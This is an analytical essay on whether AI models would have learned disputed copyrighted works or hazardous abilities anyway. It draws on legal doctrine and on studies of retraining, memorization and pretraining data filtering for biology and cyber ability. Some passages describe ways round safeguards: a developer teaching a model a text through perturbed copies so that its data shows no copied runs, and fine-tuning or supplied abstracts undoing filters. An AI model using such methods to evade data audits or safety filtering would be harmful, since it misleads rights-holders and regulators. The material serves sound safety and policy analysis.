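Trade secret law goes furthest. In *Smith v. Dravo Corp.*, a company learned a rival's secrets while negotiating to buy the rival, then decided to compete instead. It used the rival's confidential patent applications partly to make its own product different enough not to infringe. The court held that this too was misuse, because it gave the company a commercial advantage. Trade secret law can even protect knowledge of what does not work. A company that steals a list of failed experiments gets to a working product sooner,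 even though it puts none of them in the product.

Copyright law generally does not reach that far. Suppose a musician copies a song onto a laptop while writing a new one. The copy may infringe even if the new song contains too little of the original to infringe. Courts will not stop or punish the sale of a finished work that contains none of the original, and they often treat the intermediate copying as lawful too. So an author may have a claim over the copying of her book but not over a model that contains none of her expression. Whether a particular model contains any is a separate question, and if it does, the remedy can be harsh. A court once halted the release of the film *12 Monkeys* because one scene showed a copyrighted chair.

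Patent law takes a middle position. If a laboratory uses a patented microscope without permission and discovers a drug, the research may infringe the patent, but the drug does not. A court will not ban the drug, though the patent owner may ask for a "reach-through" royalty based on the drug's value. It is unclear whether courts should award these royalties. In *Monsanto v. DuPont*, a jury awarded $1 billion for DuPont's use of a patented soybean line in research, before DuPont had brought any product of its own to market.

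Lemley proposes that courts weigh three factors when deciding whether a remedy should reach such a product:

- whether the defendant broke the law knowingly, since penalties deter deliberate decisions better than accidents;
- how likely it is that the owner would have detected the violation, since a larger penalty can make up for those that nobody notices;
- how much of value the defendant added, since taking away the product also takes away that contribution.

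Trade secret law is so broad because people usually take secrets deliberately and use them out of sight, for instance in a factory process. Many patent defendants, by contrast, have never heard of the patent. Lemley would limit even trade secret law when the defendant's product has changed enough from the secret the defendant took.

A developer that knowingly and privately trained on pirated books would do badly on the first two factors. It would do well on the third if most of the model's abilities came from lawful text and the developer's own engineering. If the model would have learned the same things from the rest of its data, the books contributed little of its value, so there is less reason to give their owners control over the model. The first two factors would still count against the developer, because the copying would be just as deliberate and as hard to detect.

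### Measuring a head start

Lemley illustrates the head-start injunction with two invented competitors. Anne needs two years to turn a secret into a product, and the secret becomes public when she releases it. Benjamin steals the secret after one year. He can reach the market a year earlier than if he had waited for her release, so a court will bar him from selling for one year. If he is already selling, the court may let him continue and make him pay Anne a royalty instead. Some courts have issued permanent bans, but Lemley thinks causation cannot justify them.

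In *Winston Research Corporation v. Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company* (1965), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to set a period for a real product. Mincom, a division of Minnesota Mining, had spent four years developing a precision tape recorder. In May 1962 the head of the project left and helped found Winston Research, which hired many of Mincom's technicians. Winston then built a machine with the same precision in about 14 months.

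Both companies had removed the flywheel and made the moving parts lighter, so that the motor could correct its speed quickly. An expert testified that any technician given the task would do this, because it followed from well-known physics. The court therefore held that the general approach was not a secret, but that the exact specifications of the parts were, because Mincom had found them only through long trial and error.

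Mincom wanted a permanent ban, or at least three more years, since Winston had saved nearly three years of work. Winston argued that there should be no ban once the machine was public. The trial court had chosen two years from its judgment, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that. It said the ban should last as long as a lawful competitor would need to build such a machine after the secrets became public, which happened at about the time of the judgment. The four years Mincom had spent were the wrong measure, because such a competitor could study Mincom's machine. The 14 months Winston took seemed a fair measure. The other ten months presumably allowed for the time needed to work out how Mincom's machine was built, and for the delay Winston caused by hiring away Mincom's staff.

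The choice of comparison therefore changes the result here too. A competitor starting from nothing might have needed four years, while one starting from the published machine needed perhaps 14 months. Courts differ on which starting point to use. In a 1974 case about skis, which Lemley quotes, the same appeals court asked how long the defendant would have needed to develop its ski legitimately, by studying the rival's product or by doing its own research.

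The Ninth Circuit did remove the part of the trial court's order in *Winston* that forbade Winston to use "knowledge of what not to do". Engineers cannot set such knowledge aside when they design something, so the only way to enforce the ban would have been to stop them working in the field. What a model learned from one book is just as hard to set aside. But the court was also protecting people's freedom to use their skills and change jobs, and a developer can't claim that protection for a model.

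### Could have made it, or did make it

Winston could lawfully have found Mincom's specifications by its own trial and error, but it did not, so it was liable. That it could have done so affected only how long the ban lasted. The court said sales after the two-year ban "would not be tainted by breach of confidence", because by then Winston could have built the machine from public information.

Copyright makes a similar distinction. Infringement requires copying, but the copying need not be deliberate. Lemley cites a 1976 ruling that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" subconsciously copied the Chiffons' "He's So Fine". A songwriter who wrote the same tune without ever having heard the earlier song would have a defence, but one who copied it could not escape liability by showing that he might have come up with it himself. Patent law is stricter, because someone who invents the same thing independently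 can still infringe.

The law of evidence is therefore unusually generous. In *Nix*, the Court treated evidence that the police would have found lawfully as if they had found it that way. In trade secret law, showing that the defendant would have developed the product lawfully only shortens the remedy. One reason may be that Leaming's speech saved the police a few hours and made no difference to the evidence at trial, whereas Winston's use of the secrets let it sell a machine before other competitors could. The Court also gave great weight to the harm to the public when a jury does not hear reliable evidence of a murder.

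### Applying these rules to models

A developer that keeps its original model and says a retrained model would be just as good is in the position of the police in *Nix*. If it replaces the original with the retrained model, it is more like the agents in *Murray* who came back with a warrant. The retrained model is then an actual independent source, provided it was made independently of the original. If the developer used the original to write or select training text for the new model, what the original learned from the disputed book might pass into the new one. Even a fully independent model would not cancel the advantage the developer gained by selling the original in the meantime.

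Excluding evidence is a much more limited remedy than destroying a model. A court can exclude one item and admit another. In Williams's second trial, the jury learned about the body but not about what he said in the car. Nobody can remove one book's influence from a trained model that precisely. Destroying the model would also remove what it learned from lawful data and take the model away from users who did nothing wrong. Applying the poisonous-tree rule to AI therefore requires a stronger justification than excluding evidence does.

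The case for excusing the wrongdoer also depends on what other penalties remain. The Court in *Nix* could point to discipline and lawsuits, even if Macon is right that these seldom work against the police. An author whose book made no difference to a model may still be able to claim damages for the copying, which would leave less need to deter developers by making them give up the model. If she can't claim damages, a developer allowed to keep the model because it would have learned the material anyway faces no penalty for the copying.

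The judges in *Nix* could not rerun the December 1968 search in Iowa, so they had to use the 200 volunteers' location and plans to infer whether they would have found the body. A developer can retrain its model without the book as often as it can afford to, which can produce much better evidence than the Court had. Courts therefore have less reason to accept a developer's prediction when the developer could have run the experiment, at least on a smaller model.

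Retraining can show what a model would have learned from a given set of data, but not which data the developer would have used. If a developer says it would have bought the book, a court has to ask the kind of question it asked about the search party. An order placed with a bookseller before the download would be like the search that volunteers had already begun. A statement years later that the company could have afforded a copy would be more like the warrant that officers never applied for.

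## What does a model retrained without the disputed works still do?

A few research groups have trained models with and without certain material. They found that whether a model would have learned something anyway depends on whether it is a general skill, a fact, an exact passage or an artist's style. A model trained without a collection of works usually keeps most of its general skill and can still state facts that many other texts repeat. Whether it can still reproduce a passage depends mainly on how many near-copies the developer left in the data. A model can learn an artist's style from a few pictures, even if its training data included hardly any other art.

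### Deleting passages and training again

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. To find memorized text, they gave the model 25 of the first 50 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the other 25 exactly. The largest model did this for 175,813 sequences. The researchers then deleted such sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

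The result depended heavily on what they counted as a copy. Their weakest filter deleted only exact copies of all 50 tokens, so a copy with one comma missing would stay in the data. Stronger filters deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 consecutive tokens with a memorized sequence. These are the results for the model with 1.6 billion parameters:

| What the filter deleted | Training text left | Sequences still completed |
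|---|---|---|
| Exact copies only | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| Anything sharing 20 tokens in a row | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| Anything sharing 10 tokens in a row | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| Anything sharing 5 tokens in a row | 69.1% | 1.1% |

For the largest model, the figures were 40.7% with the weakest filter and 1.0% with the strongest.

The 20-token filter deleted only about another 0.6% of the training text, yet it brought the share down from 40% to 8%. Most of the sequences that survived the weakest filter therefore seem to have depended on a small amount of overlapping text. This weakens the first row as evidence for a developer who argues that models learn text anyway. The last row is harder to interpret because runs of five tokens are so common that the filter deleted almost a third of the data. Losing that much other text may have made the model worse at completing anything.

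### Why some passages survive

Liu and colleagues printed random samples of the sequences the retrained models still completed. After exact filtering, these included a gardening page about the bleeding heart plant, citations from a study-guide website and a genealogy page asking where the Irish McSweeney family came from. The genealogy site asks the same questions about other surnames, so a model can learn the wording from those pages and fill in the name.

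The retrained model could also still reproduce part of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Its training data still contained one version with some words replaced by dots and another with a comma missing. The researchers searched for close matches to a few randomly chosen passages that the model could still reproduce, and found near-copies of each one.

The strongest filter left mostly predictable patterns, such as the alphabet, the ten times table and a list of state abbreviations. A numbered list of American presidents also remained. Given George Washington and the start of John Adams's term, the model continued with Jefferson and Madison and the right dates. This fits OpenAI's example of a fact that many texts repeat.

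The model would have learned the times table and the Sixth Amendment anyway, and nobody owns either. But if the owner of the genealogy site asked for removal, all the pages with the same wording would belong in the forget set, yet the exact filter left many of them in. So if a retrained model still completes the text, that shows only that the developer deleted too little.

The same thing could easily happen with a novel. Two scans of one book may differ in page headers, hyphens and scanning errors, so a filter for exact copies could delete one scan and leave much of the other. A developer's report that its retrained model still recites the third chapter is weak evidence unless the developer also shows what its filter removed and where the remaining copies came from.

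Liu and colleagues found no case of a model producing a distinctive passage without either training on something close to it or continuing an obvious pattern. So their experiment doesn't support a developer who claims that its model would have written a page of somebody's novel without training on the novel.

The 40% figure also comes from an unusual sample. The researchers tested only 25-token completions from the openings of web documents, which often contain titles and standard notices. They chose sequences that the original model had completed, so its score was 100% by design. A second model trained on the same full data would probably have missed some, so subtracting 40% from 100% would overstate the counterfactual gap.

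### Learning a text that is not in the data

In the reverse experiment, the researchers tried to teach a model a text without including any long run of its words. They chose recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen, including part of a New York Times article about the sprinter Noah Lyles and a Google blog post about a quantum chip. They produced up to 2,000 altered versions of each text, then gave existing models from Google and Alibaba a little further training on them.

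One method replaced some tokens with random ones, at different positions in each version. If the text is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, one version might keep 1, 3 and 5, and another 2, 4 and 6. Neither contains two correct tokens in a row, but together they contain the whole text. When the researchers replaced about half of the tokens, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete one of the texts exactly. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also worked well, because it changes how the software divides words into tokens. Larger models generally succeeded more often.

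A developer can therefore truthfully claim that its data contains no run of, say, ten tokens from a book, even though the model learned the book from that data. A dishonest developer could exploit this, which affects what should count as proof.

A third method, cutting the text into short overlapping pieces surrounded by random tokens, mostly failed. With 25-token pieces, the models rarely reassembled the text. Scattered excerpts of a book on public websites may therefore not be enough for a model to learn a long passage. However, real excerpts are surrounded by coherent text, and large models may be better at joining them.

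### Many experiments in one training run

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reduced the computation needed for retraining by running ten experiments during a single training run. Their main model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens, which took 15 days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the training data.

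They compared the altered model with one that had the same starting parameters and, apart from the changes, the same data in the same order. This removes much of the random difference between two runs. On test questions unrelated to the experiments, the altered model scored 55.15% and the comparison model 55.51%, so the changes did little damage overall.

Only one of the ten experiments deleted memorized text to see whether the model would still complete it. It repeated the exact-copy test of Liu and colleagues on 1,000 sequences at once, and the new model still completed 74.4% of them. Many of the memorized texts the researchers found were software licences, and others were standard text such as an advertisement for the family-history company Ancestry, which probably explains part of the difference from the earlier 40%. The model also trained on about six times as much text, which could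 contain more near-copies.

A developer could delete a thousand authors' books together and answer them all with one training run, but only if deleting one book does not affect the result for another. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for such interactions by training a partly finished model on the data from one experiment and measuring whether the results of the others changed. They found no sign of interactions, but they say this check does not suit the deletion experiment.

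Deleting one work is most likely to change the effect of deleting another when the two contain the same information. If a developer deletes two newspapers' reports of the same event in one run, it cannot tell what deleting only one of them would have done. A developer could reasonably test a novel and an unrelated chemistry textbook together, but two newspapers from the same city would need separate runs as well as a joint one.

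### How often a model must see a fact

Two other experiments in the same run added text instead of deleting it, and they give some idea of how much repetition a small model needs to learn something. In one, Bordt and Pawelczyk took four texts about invented but realistic things and had another model paraphrase each of them 10,000 times. A program then added more or fewer paraphrases depending on how well the small model was learning. By the end, the program had added about 26 million tokens, and the small model could answer 25% of the questions about the four texts.

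The other experiment added test questions and their correct answers to the training data. Accuracy was about one percentage point higher on questions that appeared four times than on questions that were left out, and 19 points higher on questions that appeared 144 times.

For a model of this size, one mention of a fact among many should make almost no difference, which supports the developer's reply for facts that appear all over the data. The gap may also be close to zero for a fact that appears in only one document, but because neither model has learned it. In that case, it would be wrong to say that the model would have learned the fact anyway.

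### Style from a handful of pictures

The evidence on style comes from image generators. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, trained one on 9.11 million photographs after filtering out pictures that contained art. They checked 10,000 images by hand before and after filtering, and the number containing art fell from 315 to about 70. Most of the remaining 70 showed sculptures, installations or logos, and none was a painting. If the sample was typical, around 65,000 of the training images still contained some art.

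The researchers then trained the model a little further on 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists. They asked people to compare the results with those of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator trained on about 600 million images, many of them artworks. When Stable Diffusion received only the artist's name, people thought the photograph-trained model matched the style better 76.2% of the time. When Stable Diffusion used StyleAligned, a method that copies the style of a reference image, people preferred the photograph-trained model 31.5% of the time.

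StyleAligned worked much worse on the photograph-trained model, scoring 0.22 on an automatic measure of style similarity versus 0.47 on Stable Diffusion. So earlier training on art helps with some methods, but a model can learn to imitate a painter without it.

The huge collection of other people's art turned out to be mostly unnecessary for learning Picasso's style. This does not mean that the model would have learned his style without his paintings, because the researchers left them out of the main training and then put some of them back.

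An artist who gets her pictures removed from the main training data may therefore gain little protection from anyone who has a dozen of them and can train the model further. Ren and colleagues warn that restricting training data may not be enough to protect artistic styles. But this evidence concerns what a user could add later, so it does not show that the original model would have known her style without her work. It also applies only indirectly to a novelist's prose.

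### General skill without the disputed works

Norway's culture ministry told the National Library to measure how much copyrighted books and newspapers contribute to language models, after organisations representing Norwegian publishers complained in late 2023 about the use of their material and asked for compensation. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the 17 resulting models, each with 7 billion parameters. The rights-holders agreed to the use of their works in the study.

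The base collection contained 40 billion words and no books or newspapers under publishers' control, except some newspapers covered by an earlier agreement. The extended collection contained 82 billion words, including the disputed works. The researchers tested the models on 28 tasks and added up the scores for nine skills, such as translation, summarising and reading comprehension. The model trained on the base collection scored 413.98, and the one trained on the extended collection scored 441.83, or 6.7% higher.

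The two collections differed in more than the disputed works, though. The extended collection had 42 billion more words, but only about 27 billion of them came from the disputed books and newspapers. The rest was mostly web text, code and Wikipedia articles, which the researchers included to keep the balance between languages. So some of the 6.7% may be due to this other text.

The researchers also continued training the base model on specific groups of works. Newspapers raised the total score by 6.4% and books by 3.2%, while fiction alone lowered it by 1.4%. None of the 17 models received the same extra training on more text from the base collection, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from training for longer. Longer training can't be the whole explanation, since the model trained on fiction got worse.

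The fiction result doesn't show that a novelist's work is worthless to a developer. The same model scored highest on a measure of how varied and readable its writing was. The researchers say they need better tests for creative writing, and a total score depends on which skills it includes.

The difference almost disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, instead of from random parameters. The scores were 480.28 without the disputed works and 482.98 with them. One possible reason is that Mistral had already learned most of what the works could teach. Another is that Mistral's own training data, which the company has not disclosed, included similar works. If so, the model retrained without the disputed works had still learned from that kind of material. A developer that starts from somebody else's model has the same problem.

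After seeing the results, some rights-holders objected to the release of even the base models. De la Rosa and colleagues removed about a billion more words of newspaper text and retrained the models, and the new ones performed about as well as the old. It seems that a developer can meet a publisher's demand without much loss in performance, at least when the demand covers a small share of the text.

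### Training only on openly licensed text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, went further and used only text that, as far as they could tell, was in the public domain or under an open licence. They collected eight terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, computer code and Wikipedia. This is the alternative in which the developer replaces disputed data with lawful data instead of just removing it.

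Kandpal and colleagues first trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections, using the same training method. The model trained on openly licensed text did best on tests of academic and scientific knowledge. It did clearly worse than models trained on ordinary web text on several tests of everyday common sense. The researchers suggest that their collection has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport.

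They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. It beat older models of the same size and amount of training, including Meta's first Llama model, on more than half of the tests, and was especially good at writing code. A version trained on two trillion tokens was competitive with Llama 2. These comparisons are less controlled than the small ones because the older models differed in technical choices as well as data.

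This is good evidence that a model of this size would have learned to write code and answer science questions without unlicensed text. It is not evidence about whether the model could discuss the plot of a recent novel, because none of the tests covered that. Lawful text was plentiful for science but scarce for everyday life, so replacement worked unevenly across subjects. Unlike experiments on filtering hazardous data, this one did not aim to remove any particular ability.

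### Do the results apply to much larger models?

The models trained from scratch in these studies had at most 7 billion parameters, and the deletion experiments used even smaller ones. The most capable commercial models are far larger and train on far more text, which could change the results in different ways.

For long passages, scale seems to have two opposing effects. Among the models that Liu and colleagues trained on the same data, the largest memorized more than twice as many sequences as the smallest (175,813 compared with 76,648). A very large model may therefore memorize many passages that have no near-copies, and it would lose those if the developer removed them and trained again. But a larger training collection also contains more near-copies. The 40% and 74% completion rates for deleted sequences may therefore not hold for a frontier model. The explanation probably applies to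 frontier models better than the percentages do, because larger models were also better at rebuilding a text from altered versions.

Small models could be seriously misleading about rare facts. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, adding test questions to the training data had a larger effect on larger models. A small model might learn nothing from a document that a frontier model would memorize after training on it once. The developer would then measure no gap on the small model, though the gap on the model it sells might be large.

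The effect on general skill depends on whether the developer removes one book or everything without a licence. One book is a tiny part of any large collection, and none of these studies suggests that removing it would noticeably affect a frontier model's overall ability. Removing all unlicensed text is likely to matter more as models grow, because developers may run out of replacements. Kandpal and colleagues already had to repeat many of their sources six times to reach a trillion tokens, and some up to 16 times to reach two trillion. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which is similar in size to their model but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. That comparison mixes the effects of licensing and of much more training, but it shows how much more text developers now use. However, the supply of open text is growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

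Developers also train their models further before selling them, for example on instructions paired with good answers. In the Norwegian study, training on nearly 5,000 such examples cut the advantage of the model trained with the disputed works from 6.7% to 2.9%. A comparison made before this stage may therefore overstate the difference users would notice.

A developer that cannot afford to retrain its largest model could train smaller models of several sizes, training each size once with the disputed data and once without it. If the gap between the two versions stays near zero as size increases, and the models are large enough to have learned the material, the developer can reasonably expect a small gap in its largest model too. If the gap grows with size, the developer has no good reason to say that its largest model would have learned the material anyway.

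## Does filtering out hazardous data stop a model from gaining the ability?

A model can hardly recite a page of a novel unless it trained on something close to that page, but it may gain a dangerous ability without training on any text that describes it. The effect of leaving out hazardous data is therefore harder to predict than that of leaving out books. Filtering from the start of training has kept specialised facts out of models with up to about 7 billion parameters, but those models could still use the facts when a user supplied them. When the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the later training of a much larger model, the model still solved 81% of the tasks in a hacking test.

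### How an ability differs from a text

A model can build an ability from harmless parts, as in the earlier example of high-school chemistry. Reading a large program and working out why it crashes takes much of the skill needed to find a flaw that an attacker could use, and developers deliberately train models to fix crashes.

A model can also gain an ability from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, a few of which quoted short passages of French. Researchers could still get some basic French out of the model. If a critic had asked OpenAI to remove every French document, OpenAI would have found almost none to delete.

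A model may even infer something that no document states. Suppose separate documents give the distances from an unnamed town to several cities. A model that has learned all the distances might work out which town it is, even though a filter for the town's name would have removed none of the documents.

A model can use information it never learned if a user pastes it into the prompt or the model has a search tool. The counterfactual gap therefore depends on how the models are tested. Two models may differ greatly when they answer from memory but hardly at all when both can access the relevant paper.

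### Leaving out biology papers from the start

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with and without text on biology that could be misused. They tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of facts that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. They did not measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

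Another model drew up the filter's list of key terms from 24,453 documents that the makers of the test had collected. The stronger version deleted every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. In a weaker version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and put many of them back, so the filter removed only 4.96% there. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

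The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on some of their text more than once, so that all the models got the same amount of training. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability in the filtered models on tests of reading comprehension, common sense, and subjects such as law and history.

Measuring what the models knew about biology took more care, because some of the questions can be answered without knowing any. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology test, where random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version. On the multiple-choice version, they did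 worse than the unfiltered model but better than chance, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for such questions.

A developer could not truthfully say that a model of this size would have learned these facts anyway. But the researchers removed about one document in twelve, covering the whole subject and much else. This was in effect a test of concept removal, so we don't know what would have happened if they had removed only the 24,453 documents. A developer that receives a list of papers and deletes only those might see almost no effect.

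### Trying to teach the facts again

Anyone can train an open-weight model further, because its weights are public. To test whether further training would restore the missing knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times better than models whose makers had tried to suppress the knowledge after the original training.

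One method the researchers compared was circuit breaking, which alters a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. It quickly lost its effect even when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same training did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the hazardous facts.

The breadth of the filter may explain part of this resistance. If the deleted documents were of average length, the filter removed about 42 billion tokens from the main stage, and the later training restored less than 1% of that. The models got the specialised papers back without most of the ordinary biology that would have helped them learn from those papers. A filter that removed only the specialised papers might therefore be much easier to undo. Someone with more than two graphics processors and a day of computing time could also train for far longer than O'Brien and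 colleagues did.

The researchers also tried to make the filtered models more resistant by teaching them false biology. They had another model rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, then added the rewritten papers to the final stage of training. This often increased the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Replacing disputed data with similar text may therefore teach a model part of what the developer meant to remove.

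### When the information is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues then wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers. A model had to answer either from memory or with the abstract in the prompt. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when they had the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to draw conclusions from a scientific text.

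Circuit breaking did impair the models' use of the abstracts, so the two methods work well together. No combination of them withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and gave it the abstract.

This result matters more now that models work as agents and search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find a paper with a search tool, so can the person using the model, who then gains little from its help. That reply is fair when a single abstract answers the question. It is less convincing when the task requires finding, understanding and combining dozens of papers, which their questions did not test. A capable model could save a novice months of work on such a task.

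A filtered model can still use hazardous information that it is given. One proposal for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers is to keep the hazardous knowledge in a separate database and connect it only for users the developer trusts. A vaccine researcher could then get help that an anonymous user could not. This works only if the papers in the database are hard to find elsewhere. It does not work for open-weight models, because users can connect them to any database they like.

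### A smaller effect at Anthropic

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored each document for harmfulness, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered. The filtered collection started from a larger pool, so both contained the same number of documents. The difference between the models therefore doesn't come from training on less text.

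The score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, while tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose showed no significant loss. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only the score above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Both descriptions are correct, but the unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the filter could not have lowered its score by much.

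As with a fact too rare for a small model to learn, the small gap does not mean that the model learned the material from other sources. The remaining 5.8 points also do not prove that the filtered model knew anything dangerous, because always choosing the longest answer earns a much higher score on the biology part of the test.

The study also gives a reason to distrust claims about a filter's accuracy. The researchers compared their classifiers on artificial documents that other models had written, and the best was a large model that followed written instructions about what counts as harmful. But when they added it as a second check on the documents their chosen classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. They think real training documents may differ too much from the artificial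 ones. So a developer who wants to show that filtering removed an ability has to test the trained model, not just the filter.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that deletes whole documents must either leave a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless article or delete the whole article. Rathi and Radford avoided this tradeoff by filtering individual tokens. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping ordinary biology, which is closely related. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

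Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering tokens. In the first, the model still reads the medical words, but the training program does not adjust the parameters to predict them. The second also replaces the words with a placeholder, so the model never reads them. The first keeps sentences intact, but they warn that the model might still learn something about medicine from reading the words in context. They cite earlier work on related effects, including a 2024 paper by Treutlein and co-workers on models that infer facts from scattered training data.

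To compare token filtering with document filtering, they set each filter to remove between 3% and 50% of the text and trained a 521-million-parameter model on each filtered dataset. For any given loss of medical knowledge, token filtering reduced knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

The largest models trained with token filtering scored about as well as chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. When they answered health questions in their own words, they were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Filtering by document had a milder effect.

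They also found that the largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model would with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Their models spanned only about a hundredfold range of computation, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending a curve to models smaller than any they trained. It is better treated as a sign of a very large effect than as a precise measurement.

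The change with size is more informative. If large models could easily work out what a filter had removed, the gap should shrink as models grow, but it widened. A simplified version of the curves shows how this can happen. Let C be the amount of computation, and suppose that the error on medical text is C^(−b) for unfiltered models and C^(−c) for filtered ones, with c smaller than b. An unfiltered model then needs only C/s to match the filtered one, where

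s = C^(1−c/b)

If c is half of b, a hundred times more computation makes s ten times larger. The filtered model falls further behind the unfiltered one, but its error still falls as C increases. A safety body concerned with a fixed level of ability should therefore expect filtering to delay a model from reaching that level, perhaps for a long time, but should not assume that the model will never reach it.

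This evidence covers models of at most 1.8 billion parameters and a subject, medicine, with a large, distinctive vocabulary that is fairly easy for a filter to recognise. Code that exploits a flaw could be harder to filter because it may look just like other code.

Rathi and Radford also found that filters that make mistakes can work if the developer sets them to remove more text than seems necessary, though this also removes more harmless material. They mention the concern that models which learn efficiently might pick up an ability from a few examples the filter missed, which would make such mistakes more serious as models improve.

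### Moonshot's hacking test

In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and planned to publish its weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. It kept general coding tasks. Unusually, it also tested a version of the model without these cuts. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers mentioned filtering hazardous data, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the effect.

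Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The new model solved 57.2 percentage points more tasks than its predecessor without the cuts and 47.7 points more with them, so about five sixths of the gain remained. A developer could cite this as evidence that the model would have learned to hack anyway, by learning to program well.

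That may be true, but the comparison does not show it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 with much more training added at the end. Moonshot therefore seems to have removed cyber data only from the later stages, without retraining the model from scratch. K3 had presumably learned much about software flaws from its original training data, and general coding practice could then have taught the model to use this knowledge more effectively. If so, the released model's ability still depends partly on security texts that Moonshot left in the earlier stages.

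Maier's (2026) commentary on the release, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the growth in hacking ability to security-related text in its general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that offensive ability emerges from general training data and that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. The reinforcement learning tasks make this doubtful, because practising them trains the model directly in a closely related skill, whatever its developer intended.

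The test probably understates the gap. According to Maier, a model passed a task if it succeeded in any of three attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a pass rate of 90.5% would correspond to a success rate of about 54% per attempt, and 81% to about 43%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%.

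The model also received the program's source code and a short hint about the flaw. As with the biology abstracts, this reduced how much it had to know in advance. If the model had needed to find the flaw itself, the missing data might have mattered more, or less if finding flaws depends mostly on reading code well.

Without a version trained from scratch on data with no security material, we cannot say how much of the 81% comes from general skill. The result does show that removing recognisable hacking material late in training leaves a strong coding model very capable of hacking.

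The cuts may still have served Moonshot's stated purpose, which was to avoid releasing open weights that would push the limits of hacking ability. By the company's own count, the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model, and the released version did not. A 9.5-point gap can matter a great deal to a developer that wants to stay below a rival, even if it makes very little difference to a hospital whose software either version can break into.

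### Stop filtering, or filter more?

When removing hazardous data makes little difference to a model's ability, a developer may conclude that removal is pointless, and a safety body may conclude that the developer removed too little. The result of a single narrow removal fits both conclusions. The invented scores below are for two abilities, recalling facts about viruses and finding flaws in software. Random guessing would score 0.25 on the virus questions.

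| What the developer removes | Virus facts | Finding flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The listed documents | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| The whole hazardous subject | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Neighbouring subjects as well | 0.26 | 0.45 |

Removing the listed documents produces the same gap of 0.02 for both abilities. The safety body is right about the virus facts, since removing the whole subject works. The developer is right in practice about finding flaws, because the score falls substantially only when the developer removes a large part of what makes the model useful for programming, which few developers would accept.

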